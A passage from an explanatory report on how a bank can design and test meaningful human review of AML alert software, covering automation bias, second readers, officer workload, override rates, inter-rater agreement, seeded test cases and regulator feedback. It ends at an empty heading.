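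Citing sources can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But doctors resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A well-cited draft on the tile importer could be just as persuasive if the invoice were missing.

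*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains why: if checking is more trouble than the occasional mistake, a rational person won't check. "Round sums: +0.31" gives the officer nothing to check, whereas she can check "No invoice found for transfers 4 and 5" in about 20 seconds if it comes with a link to the folder the software searched.

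*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared full, partial and no explanations of a suggested solution in two tasks: 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. A bank could hardly hide some of the reasons for an alert from the person who is legally responsible for the report, but it could show them in stages, as the third step does.

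Investigators seem to prefer explanations that follow a path of payments. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated these above lists of contributing factors, which they found tiring to interpret. The study measured their ratings, not their decisions, and research on fraud analysts gives good reason to treat the two separately.

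### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments used the same three professional analysts, who reviewed card payments for a large online retailer. The retailer's software approved low-risk payments and declined high-risk ones, and the analysts handled those in between. In both experiments, they worked first with the payment data alone, then with the software's risk score as well, and finally with the score and one of three kinds of explanation, including SHAP.

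*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding a model's score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work and found that the score helped, while explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions.

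| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |

The second team used the true fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent. It also let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could in their ordinary work, and increased the number of payments in each condition from 200 or 300 to 500.

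The share of fraud accounts for part of the disagreement. The 2021 results give the analysts' error rates separately for fraudulent and honest payments, which allows a rough estimate of their accuracy with 15% fraud. They would have scored about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78 to 80% with the explanations. Data alone would no longer have ranked first, even with no change in how the analysts worked. But the score would still have come last, so the mix of payments can't explain why it helped in 2022. The analysts also behaved differently. With the score on screen, they caught a quarter of the fraud in the first experiment and half in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to seeing little fraud judged badly when half of the payments were fraudulent.

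They also argue that accuracy was the wrong measure. An analyst who approved every payment in 2022 would have scored 85%, higher than the accuracy in any of the real conditions. They instead calculated how much of the possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud nearly four times as heavily as a blocked honest purchase of the same value. The loss was 9.5% with data alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7 to 11.6% with explanations, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

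As a placebo, some analysts saw explanations made of randomly chosen factors, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The results were about as good as with genuine explanations. Yet genuine explanations made the analysts feel better informed. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score and 27 to 36% with explanations. The preferences of the 24 anti-money-laundering professionals may likewise be a poor guide to how well they would decide.

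Both experiments have limits. Three people is a very small sample, and they met the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the changes. A minor result may be the most relevant to Tarn Bank. When the analysts saw the score, they passed only 2.2% of payments to a senior colleague, down from 5.9%, without catching more fraud. An officer who sees a score early may likewise stop asking for further evidence, which is another reason to show it third.

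### When people and AI do better together

If neither forcing steps nor explanations reliably help, the officer and the software may do no better together than one of them would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results.

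| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than its better member alone, except when that member was the person. In one experiment they describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, worse than the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore advice about it.

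The officer is better than the software at judging whether the invoice explains three of the transfers, because the software didn't have the invoice. The software is better at comparing the firm's payments with those of thousands of other firms. A bank should therefore give each the part it does better, instead of having both answer the whole question and letting the officer choose between their answers. In 2024 the benefit of dividing the work this way was mostly conjecture, because only three of the experiments had divided it in advance, and their results were inconclusive.

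The same researchers updated this work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 newer papers on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. Again, people did better with AI than without it (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). This time, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These associations come from very different experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the results support a trial of divided work more than a firm rule.

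*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 medical trial in which doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both approaches led to better results than conventional reference material, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

A bank can't leave the decision to the better performer, because the officer or the bank still bears the legal duties described earlier when the software is wrong. The averages also come from tasks with known answers, and decisions about money laundering seldom have them.

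### A second reader

A bank can also keep the officer's and the algorithm's judgements separate and bring in another person when they conflict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this approach on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. One person and an AI judged each case independently, and their answer stood if they agreed. Otherwise, a second person decided, also without seeing any advice.

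This was more accurate in all ten sets than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People tend to stick to their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who held a correct view kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The officer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes before signing, so Tarn Bank should want to know how well the method works when the software is wrong.

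Berger and colleagues needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the data, and in about a third on average. At Tarn Bank, that could mean 200 of 600 cases. The researchers calculated their results by combining people's past answers, so nobody has shown that the method works as well with staff who know a colleague will settle their disagreements.

The order of the steps also matters. If the officer saw the software's recommendation first, she could avoid a second review by agreeing with it. If a second reader saw only the cases in which she disagreed, rejecting the recommendation would always create work for a colleague. Tarn Bank could remove this disincentive by also sending the second reader a random selection of cases in which she agreed. The second reader should see the transfers and the invoice, but not the score or the officer's view.

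A senior person is the natural choice for the second person. In the five data sets that allowed the comparison, a weak second person made the method slightly worse than ordinary advice, while a strong one improved it by 6 to 17 points. The AI can also be the second reader, but *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* warns that junior doctors, who gain most from a correct alert, can also suffer most from a wrong one.

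### Twelve minutes

Tarn Bank's investigators can't pick out exactly the 500 cases that merit a report, so suppose they send the officer 600 a month, or 30 a day over 20 working days. If she reviews for six hours a day, she can give each case 12 minutes, which is exactly how long the five steps take.

That leaves no slack, so a case with three accounts instead of one would take time from the next. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) also assumes that an analyst has six productive hours a day, but it allows 20 minutes for each alert, the same as FinCEN's estimate for a case. At that pace the officer could decide 18 cases a day, and the queue would grow by 12 a day.

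| Arrangement | Cases for the officer | Minutes per case | Extra staff time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 600 | 12 | – |
| Investigators hold back 100 weak cases | 500 | 14.4 | None |
| A deputy decides 200 cases | 400 | 18 | 60 hours |
| A second full-time officer | 300 | 24 | 120 hours |
| One officer, plus a second reader for 200 cases | 600 | 12 | 40 hours |

Delegation works only if the deputy has the same authority and time per case as the officer, so the table allows 18 minutes for each delegated case. The bank also has to decide which 200 cases to delegate. If the deputy got the cases that the software labelled straightforward, and reviewed them quickly for that reason, the software would in effect be deciding them.

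If investigators hold back weak cases, the bank may miss some that merit a report, because the officer never sees them. If ten of those 100 cases merited a report, the bank would gain 2.4 minutes per case but fail to file ten reports a month.

Better preparation gives the officer more time to think without adding to the 12 minutes. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), 14 analysts from two securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerated their use of AI. Those with a software-prepared evidence report finished 43% faster and detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases, without significantly more false alarms. They particularly liked that the reports covered each claim separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole document. If the officer's five minutes of reading shrank by the same proportion, she would save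 about two minutes a case, or 21 hours a month.

But the person or program that prepares the file can leave something out. A simple protection is to include an index of every document the bank holds on the customer, including those the preparer didn't use. The officer would then see "pro forma invoice, 2 March" even if the summary didn't mention it.

Preparation also helps less if the bank uses the time saved to give officers more cases. Naik and colleagues intended their drafting tool for investigators who refine the text, and expressly not for "approve-and-go" use. The three analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) said that drafted narratives made alerts easier to assess, but they had only 302 alerts between them in a month, or about five each per working day. An officer with 30 cases a day is much more likely to approve drafts without refining them.

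The time paperwork takes can also distort the decision. If the officer rejected 100 of the 600 cases and wrote up each one herself, at FinCEN's figure of 25 minutes per case, the write-ups would take about 42 of her 120 hours and leave less than eight minutes to review each case. Her provisional view and the two explanations already contain her reasons, so an assistant could draft the note from them for her to check.

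### Conditions outside the screen

A well-designed screen is of little use if the officer can't act on what she finds. Agudo and colleagues say that human oversight requires, among other things, skills, experience, motivation, time and the ability to disagree. A bank provides or withholds most of these through access rights, training, job descriptions and pay.

The officer needs to be able to open the source records, meaning the account, the customer's messages and the documents. If she has to ask another department for an invoice and wait two days, she will usually rely on the summary.

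**Training on known errors.** The results of the trained doctors in Pakistan suggest that general warnings about AI are of limited use. Medical research cited by Buçinca and colleagues also indicates that prompting people as they decide works better than teaching them about bias beforehand. The officer should learn specific facts about her own software, such as that only 32% of its recommendations to escalate are right and that it doesn't use invoices. Agudo and colleagues describe a case where reviewers aren't shown such facts. A tool in Catalonia rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, but its screen doesn't show that only 18% of those it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time.

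Tarn Bank's rules already let the officer close a case on her own authority. She should also be able to send it back with a question, such as "Who is the man behind the two £20,000 payments?" If her manager counts every returned case as late, she can't use that power in practice. Each returned case also needs a due date, because the legal deadline keeps running.

**Protection from retaliation.** The EU's general duty to protect the compliance officer doesn't specify who sets her bonus. If the tile importer were a valued client of the business-banking division, and that division's head could cut the officer's pay or move her to another job, the officer would have a reason to find the innocent explanation convincing. A bank can leave those decisions to its board and have the officer report to the board directly. The same protection has to cover an officer who closes cases that her managers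 would rather report as a precaution.

**Pay and targets.** *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* reports evidence that people choose to engage with explanations more often when they are paid more for better performance. Tarn Bank's target of 60 alerts a day instead rewards staff for skipping the explanations. The bank could base part of their pay on the quality of a random sample of their files, judged by someone who doesn't know whether each decision agreed with the software. Rewarding disagreement itself would be a mistake, since staff could reject a few harmless recommendations each week to earn the reward.

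### Urgent reports and tired reviewers

These extra steps slow down reports that may be urgent. If the tile importer had a sixth transfer waiting, ten more minutes of thought would matter little, but a queue like Block's would matter a great deal. Extra steps become dangerous when a bank adds them without adding people. If Tarn Bank required 20 minutes per case and kept one officer, 240 cases would be waiting after a month, and a new case would wait more than 13 working days.

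Urgent cases should therefore skip the queue but still go through the steps in the same order. The bank can mark a case as urgent if a payment is pending or there is a possible link to terrorism, send it to whichever officer is free, and have a deputy on call in case no officer is available. The officer would still spend six minutes reading the evidence and writing her view before seeing the draft, but she could leave out the two explanations.

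The law also limits how long she can deliberate. Because the UK's threshold for suspicion is so low, a provisional view such as "I suspect the last two transfers, 70%" arguably already obliges her to report as soon as practicable. She can spend a few more minutes checking whether the draft changes her mind, but she shouldn't hold the report for a week to make it more complete. The power to delay is mainly for cases where she doesn't yet know whether she suspects anything. The 30-day limit gives US banks more time.

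Fatigue is the harder problem. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. An officer who writes 30 provisional views a day may eventually type "consistent with laundering, 80%" each time. The workers in Buçinca's study answered only 26 questions, in about 15 minutes, so their results can't show whether the benefit would last a month.

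Tarn Bank could reduce the burden by requiring some steps only in certain cases. Once the screen is set up to show the evidence before the recommendation, doing so takes no extra effort, so the bank can do it for every case. It can also require the one-minute provisional view every time. Writing out both explanations for all 600 cases takes 20 hours a month. Requiring them only for a random third and for cases with serious consequences would save up to 13 of those hours. The bank should not require them only when the officer disagrees with the software, because a tired officer would soon learn that agreeing is quicker.

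## Testing whether the review is real

An officer who types "consistent with laundering, 80%" into every provisional view still completes all five steps in the right order, so her manager can't tell from the finished reports that she has stopped thinking. To find out, Tarn Bank has to measure the review itself, but staff can improve most of the available numbers without reviewing any better.

### The override rate

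The override rate is easy to collect, because the case system already records each recommendation and each decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that organisations should analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they assessed it, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The ICO is now revising its guidance on automated decisions, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

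A very low override rate limits how much good the reviewers can do. Tarn Bank's software is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 alerts. It recommends escalating 950 harmless ones and closing 50 real cases. Reviewers who override 1% of its recommendations change 100 outcomes. Even if every change is right, they correct only a tenth of the errors and may miss all 50 real cases.

A higher rate guarantees nothing. Here are three teams that each override 10% of recommendations:

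| Which 1,000 recommendations the team rejects | Errors corrected | New errors made | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the wrong ones | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 1,000 of all 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| A random 1,000 of the 1,400 escalations | 679 | 321 | 371 |

The team that rejects only escalations ends up with 642 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for the software alone, but it misses three-quarters of the real cases. Analysts who close escalations to clear their queue would produce similar numbers. Setting a target for the override rate would only encourage token rejections. The bank learns more by counting overrides of "close" and "escalate" separately and reading some of them.

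### Time per case and evidence opened

The case system can also log how long a file stays open and which documents the reviewer looks at. These logs would have shown that the café's report was signed in 50 seconds. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a reviewer can read about 200 words in that time, which would hardly cover the draft.

An average review time can hide sign-offs made without reading the file. An officer who signs half her cases in one minute and spends 23 minutes on each of the others averages the planned 12 minutes. The bank should count the decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file, and compare cases of similar size. A long review time is only weak evidence that the officer read the file, since she may have spent part of it on the phone.

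A log of which documents the officer opened is more informative if the bank knows which one matters. If she never opened the tile importer's invoice, she can't have noticed that it explained three of the five transfers. But the log doesn't show that she read what she opened, because staff who know about it can click through every attachment in 20 seconds and leave the file open over lunch. A provisional view that mentions a fact found only in the source documents is harder to fake.

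Neither measure makes a good target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists earlier attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare items. People still missed rare items disproportionately when researchers made them wait before answering. When an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, they didn't search more thoroughly or miss fewer items.

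### Agreement between independent reviewers

If two careful analysts often reach different decisions on the same file, at least one of them is often wrong. Suppose two of Tarn Bank's analysts independently review the same 500 alerts without seeing the recommendations:

| | Second analyst escalates | Second analyst closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst escalates | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First analyst closes | 30 | 420 | 450 |
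| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

They agree on 440 alerts, or 88%. Most of that agreement would arise by chance, because each of them closes nine alerts in ten. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each analyst closed 90% of alerts at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is so low because the analysts agreed on only 20 of the 80 alerts that at least one of them wanted to escalate, as the table shows.

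Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the analysts had each escalated half the alerts and still agreed on 88%, kappa would have been 0.76. Tarn Bank can track kappa over time in one queue but shouldn't compare the analysts' figure with the investigators'.

Perfect agreement between two analysts can be a bad sign. If both copy the software, their kappa will be 1, which is why neither should see its recommendation. If both trust building firms, they will also agree, and they will be wrong about the same customers. Colleagues who sit together can raise their kappa by discussing the files first.

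### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a more experienced reviewer with more time decides the case again without knowing the first decision. The bank treats her answer as the standard, so it can estimate how often the first reviewer was wrong as well as how often the two disagree.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a crime laboratory in Houston tests its second review of bullets and cartridge cases. The second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions, but in 40 cases the laboratory hid them. The two examiners, both trained specialists looking at the same objects, reached different conclusions in eight of those cases and then settled every difference by discussion. A second examiner who had read the notes might have raised fewer objections.

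Supervisors sometimes re-review a bank's files themselves. Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, fined First Nations Bank of Canada after finding unreported suspicious transactions in 31% of the case files it reviewed, according to AMLP Forum's *FINTRAC imposes a $601,139.80 penalty on First Nations Bank of Canada*. A regulator may choose files that look doubtful, so the share across the whole bank could be lower.

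In medicine, where second readers are common, the evidence for them is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one experiment in which having two people search reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it didn't. Harmless cases bore second readers too, and a second reader may go easy on a colleague whose writing she recognises. Tarn Bank can limit favouritism by removing names and choosing the files at random after the first decision. It can't remove the second reader's own mistakes, so it should call the result a disagreement rate until someone works out who was right.

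### Samples of closed alerts

Re-reviewing the officer's cases doesn't cover alerts that were closed before reaching her, so the bank has to sample those closures too. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, describes an example in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). A bank used a machine-learning model to close low-risk alerts automatically, staff checked a sample, and the bank tracked the percentage wrongly closed.

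The difficulty is that wrong closures are rare. Suppose 50 missed cases remain among Tarn Bank's 8,600 closures and an investigator examines 300 at random. She should expect to find one or two. The chance that she finds none is roughly

(1 − 300/8,600)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.17.

In about one month in six, then, the sample will contain no missed cases and the process will look perfect. But if she finds none, there could still be as many as 85 missed cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. If she finds two, the best estimate is 57, but the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 205.

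These figures hold only if she recognises every missed case she reviews. If she recognises 80%, the chance of finding none rises to 24%. An examiner who approves everything will report a perfect result each month, and so will a manager who picks the files and avoids awkward ones.

A larger sample is more likely to include a missed case but takes longer to review. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, Tarn Bank needs to examine about 500 closures, which takes 167 hours at 20 minutes each.

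The bank can expect to find more missed cases with the same 300 files by sampling more heavily where mistakes are most likely. As calculated earlier, the 975 closures nearest the cut-off contain 25 of the 50 missed cases. If the investigator takes 150 files from that group and 150 from the other 7,625, she should find about four missed cases, and the chance of finding none falls to about 1%. To estimate the total, she then has to count each missed case near the cut-off as 6.5 and each one from the larger group as 51. A single find in the larger group can therefore double the estimate, but the bank shouldn't dismiss it as a fluke, because it may be the only sign of a scheme that the model scores as harmless.

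### Samples from below the alert threshold

Some laundering never produces an alert. One of the rules behind the café's alert matches credits of more than three times the account's usual monthly income, which is £45,000 for the café. If the building-supplies company had sent £44,000, that rule would not have matched the payment. In a below-the-line test, investigators examine payments that fell just short of a threshold, such as credits between 2.5 and three times the usual monthly income.

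The natural comparison is with the alerts the bank already reads, 5% of which merit a report. Suppose investigators examine 200 of the smaller credits and find that four, or 2%, merit one. The threshold then looks defensible, although with a sample of 200 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If they found 20, or 10%, the bank would be ignoring payments twice as likely to merit a report as its ordinary alerts. The rate in U.S. Bank's tests, described earlier, averaged 50%.

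Banks can also test above the line by checking the alerts just over a threshold. If almost none of them turn out to be suspicious, the bank can raise the threshold and spend the time elsewhere. The HKMA found that several of the Hong Kong banks used both tests to adjust their settings.

Managers can easily influence the result because they decide how far below the alert threshold to look. A narrow band, or one around a rule that rarely matters, will uncover little suspicious activity. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that US regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let the number of available staff determine their test results. Even an honest test covers only payments close to an existing rule's threshold, so it offers no way to search for a scheme that no rule targets.

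### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases let the bank test its reviewers without waiting for rare errors to occur. The quality team invents a customer whose payments plainly merit a report, attaches a recommendation to close the alert, and puts it in the ordinary queue. Only one closure recommendation in 172 is wrong, so without seeded cases the bank would have to re-examine more than 10,000 recommendations to find 60 mistakes.

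Suppose Tarn Bank seeds 60 such cases in a month and its analysts escalate 45. Their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. If they did equally well on the 50 real cases that the software recommends closing, they would miss 12 or 13, or between 8 and 19 given that interval. The catch rate can distinguish good reviewers from a month with few mistakes to find, which is hard to do with a sample of closures.

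The bank also needs seeds with correct recommendations. Otherwise an analyst could score 100% by escalating everything that looked slightly odd. The officer needs a different kind of seed, such as a draft report that leaves out an invoice that is in the file.

Staff who know they are being tested may try harder. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as one reason announced tests can overstate accuracy in crime laboratories. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

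The Houston laboratory therefore disguises its tests. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 and completed 901, all of them satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. Some noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer's, and others noticed fingerprints that were "too good". Because every completed test was satisfactory, the results can't show who is weak or whether standards are slipping. The tests still exposed faults in procedure. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check.

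Seeding may itself improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. They found it more often when the researchers scattered extra displays containing the letter through the task and told them the answer after each one. False alarms hardly changed. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays made the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets similar to those they contained. Seeded cases about cash deposits might therefore do little to help a bank's analysts notice false invoices. A catch rate measured during seeding may also fall if the bank stops.

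### Threat projection at airports

Airports have used seeding the longest. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. The screener then learns from a message whether she found a projected item, missed one, or raised an alarm when the system had projected nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

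Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were one standard deviation above average at finding projected items had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that seeding measures a real skill.

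However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. Some projected images may have been easy because they looked wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample, and 24% of the images showed visible flaws. The share of projected items that screeners found at the European airport also rose over the years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Tarn Bank's 75% probably overstates the share of real cases its analysts catch.

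Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projections per screener for individual scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9, which took an average of 481 projections.

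Each of Tarn Bank's eight or nine analysts would see about seven of the 60 seeds a month. An analyst whose true catch rate is 75% would catch four or fewer of the seven in about a quarter of months, by bad luck alone. At seven a month, she would need more than a year to reach 100 seeds and nearly six years to reach 481. The bank can use seeds to judge the team or choose training topics, but it would be unfair to discipline an analyst over one month's score.

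Medicine offers less evidence, because hospitals rarely seem to hide known cases among real patients. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues, described earlier, came close, but it didn't test seeding as a way to check individual doctors.

### Keeping invented cases out of real reports

A seeded case that reached the FIU would waste the unit's time and could put a false suspicion into a police database. The Houston laboratory faced a similar danger with fingerprints. It registered staff members' prints under false names in the local database. It based the tests only on property and non-violent crimes, because its examiners don't search state or federal databases in those cases.

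Tarn Bank could protect its reports as follows:

1. The quality team invents the whole customer. It doesn't add false payments to a real person's account, and it checks that no real customer has the same name or company.
2. A separate system, closed to analysts and officers, holds the list of seeds.
3. If an investigator writes to the invented customer or asks another department for a document, the message goes to the quality team, which answers in character.
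4. When the reviewer has saved her decision, the screen reveals the test and explains the right answer. For the officer, this happens before any report can leave the bank.
5. The filing software refuses to send a report whose case number is on the list.
6. Each month someone outside the review team confirms that every seed has come out of the queue, the statistics and the data for training the next model.

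Airports also require a screener who spots a projected item to examine the bag again without it, because the passenger may be carrying a real one. A bank that ignored the first rule and altered a genuine account would likewise have to review that account again without the alterations.

Staff should know that seeding happens but not which cases are seeds. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the airport was monitoring them this way. In Houston, an analyst who correctly identifies a test wins a gift card and has to explain what gave it away, so that the laboratory can make better tests. A wrong guess costs a dollar. Tarn Bank should also tell staff roughly how many seeds to expect and what it will do with the scores. Otherwise, the first person to discover a fake customer could reasonably think that management had set a trap.

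Houston's target came to about 70 tests a month, and its staff reckon that such a programme needs at least two full-time people. A bank may need fewer because its files are electronic, but copying old cases with new names would save work only until analysts began to recognise them. Seeds in the queue also can't test the monitoring that generates alerts, because they start as alerts. To test that too, the bank would need something like the airports' covert tests, with employees making agreed payments through real accounts.

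### Feedback from FIUs and the missing ground truth

All the measures so far compare a reviewer with a colleague, a log or an invented answer, and none checks her decision against whether the customer was in fact laundering money. Only an investigation can establish that, and banks rarely learn the result.

Some FIUs do grade reports. In *Connecting the Dots*, Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam (2026) studied the FIUs of 20 countries for the campaign group Transparency International. Italy's FIU sends banks a list of their weaker reports, divided into those without enough evidence to support the suspicion and those with some evidence but low risk overall. Colombia's gives each reporting firm a monthly score for completeness and relevance. Such feedback could show Tarn Bank that it was filing defensively. The European Union (2024) has also legislated for more feedback. Directive 2024/1640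 requires FIUs to report every year to the EU's anti-money-laundering authority on the feedback they give.

However, FIUs can only pass on the feedback they receive, and the same study found that they often struggle to get it systematically from police and prosecutors. In the US, agencies supplied inconsistent data and disagreed about what "useful" meant. *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), hosted by the Egmont Group, the international association of FIUs, also lists weak feedback among the problems in less effective countries.

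The available figures on the usefulness of reports measure different things. In Italy, one report in 16 filed between 2009 and 2021 contributed relevant information to criminal proceedings. In Singapore, 29% of what the FIU passed on in 2024 started or supported an investigation. German police used about 6% of the intelligence that their FIU sent unprompted in 2020. In China, as of 2016, investigators used 97% of what they had requested from the FIU and 3% of what it sent on its own initiative. Usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether the police were already interested. A bank that rewarded staff for "useful" reports would encourage them to write about customers already under investigation and neglect new suspects.

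The most serious gap is that an FIU can comment only on reports it has received, which excludes the 50 cases that Tarn Bank closed. A police request for a customer's records is one of the few outside clues that a closure was wrong, so the bank should check whether it had earlier closed an alert on that customer. Such requests arrive late and don't prove guilt, but they come from people who haven't seen the software's score.

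Banks tend to measure activity in place of ground truth. According to the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, they judge their monitoring by figures such as the number of alerts and the share that lead to a report. Staff can raise that share by reporting more alerts, even if their suspicions are no better founded.

Tests of new software have the same weakness. In a month of live use, the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* raised the yield of alerts from 61% to 89%, as judged by three analysts who also read the system's narrative about each alert. If the narratives made them more likely to agree, the yield would have risen even if the alerts were no better. Artificial data come with known answers, but *TRACK* (2026), a paper on finding laundering in payment networks, warns that they may lack the noise and reporting delays of a real bank's data. AMLA's draft guidelines,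 as CMS summarises them, ask banks to use the outcomes of past escalations and reports when they review their monitoring. That is sensible as long as the bank remembers that most of those outcomes are its own earlier decisions.

### Thresholds for action

Every measure misses something, so Tarn Bank should track several and decide in advance which results require a response. The levels below are examples, and a real bank would set its own from a few months of data.

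| Measure | Level that triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded laundering cases caught | 36 or fewer of 60 in a month | Cut the daily target and re-review recent closures |
| Missed cases in a random sample of closures | 10 or more of 900 in a quarter | Lower the cut-off while investigators look for a pattern |
| Payments just below a threshold that merit a report | A larger share than among alerts | Lower that threshold |
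| Officer's decisions in under two minutes | More than 5% in a month | Send those files for blind re-review |
| Kappa between analysts | Below its usual range for two quarters | Discuss the disputed files and rewrite the guidance |
| Override rate, for "close" or "escalate" | Half or double its usual level | Read a sample of decisions and check for software changes |

A trigger should respond to real decline without going off constantly. If the analysts' true catch rate stays at 75%, they will catch 36 or fewer of 60 seeds in less than 1% of months, compared with about 95% of months if the rate falls to 50%. The trigger for closures is much weaker. With 50 missed cases a month, it goes off by chance in about 4% of quarters, but if missed cases double to 100, it goes off in only about 60%. The bank might therefore not notice a doubling for six months, which is a good reason to take extra samples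 near the cut-off.

Some events should prompt a test whatever the numbers show. The Hong Kong banks' policies listed triggers such as a surge in alerts, a change in products and a new laundering method, according to HKMA. Tarn Bank should also test after any model update or staff cut.

Someone must be responsible for responding to the test results. Comsure's *JFSC 2025 SAR Thematic Examination Feedback*, a summary of the Jersey regulator's findings, lists it as good practice for firms to send test results to the board and track each remedy until it is complete. Managers who have to pay for more analysts have a reason to question a bad result, and managers at U.S. Bank stopped the tests altogether. Tarn Bank's board should approve the levels and the responses before the first results arrive, and nobody below the board should be able to suspend a test.

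## Recording the decision

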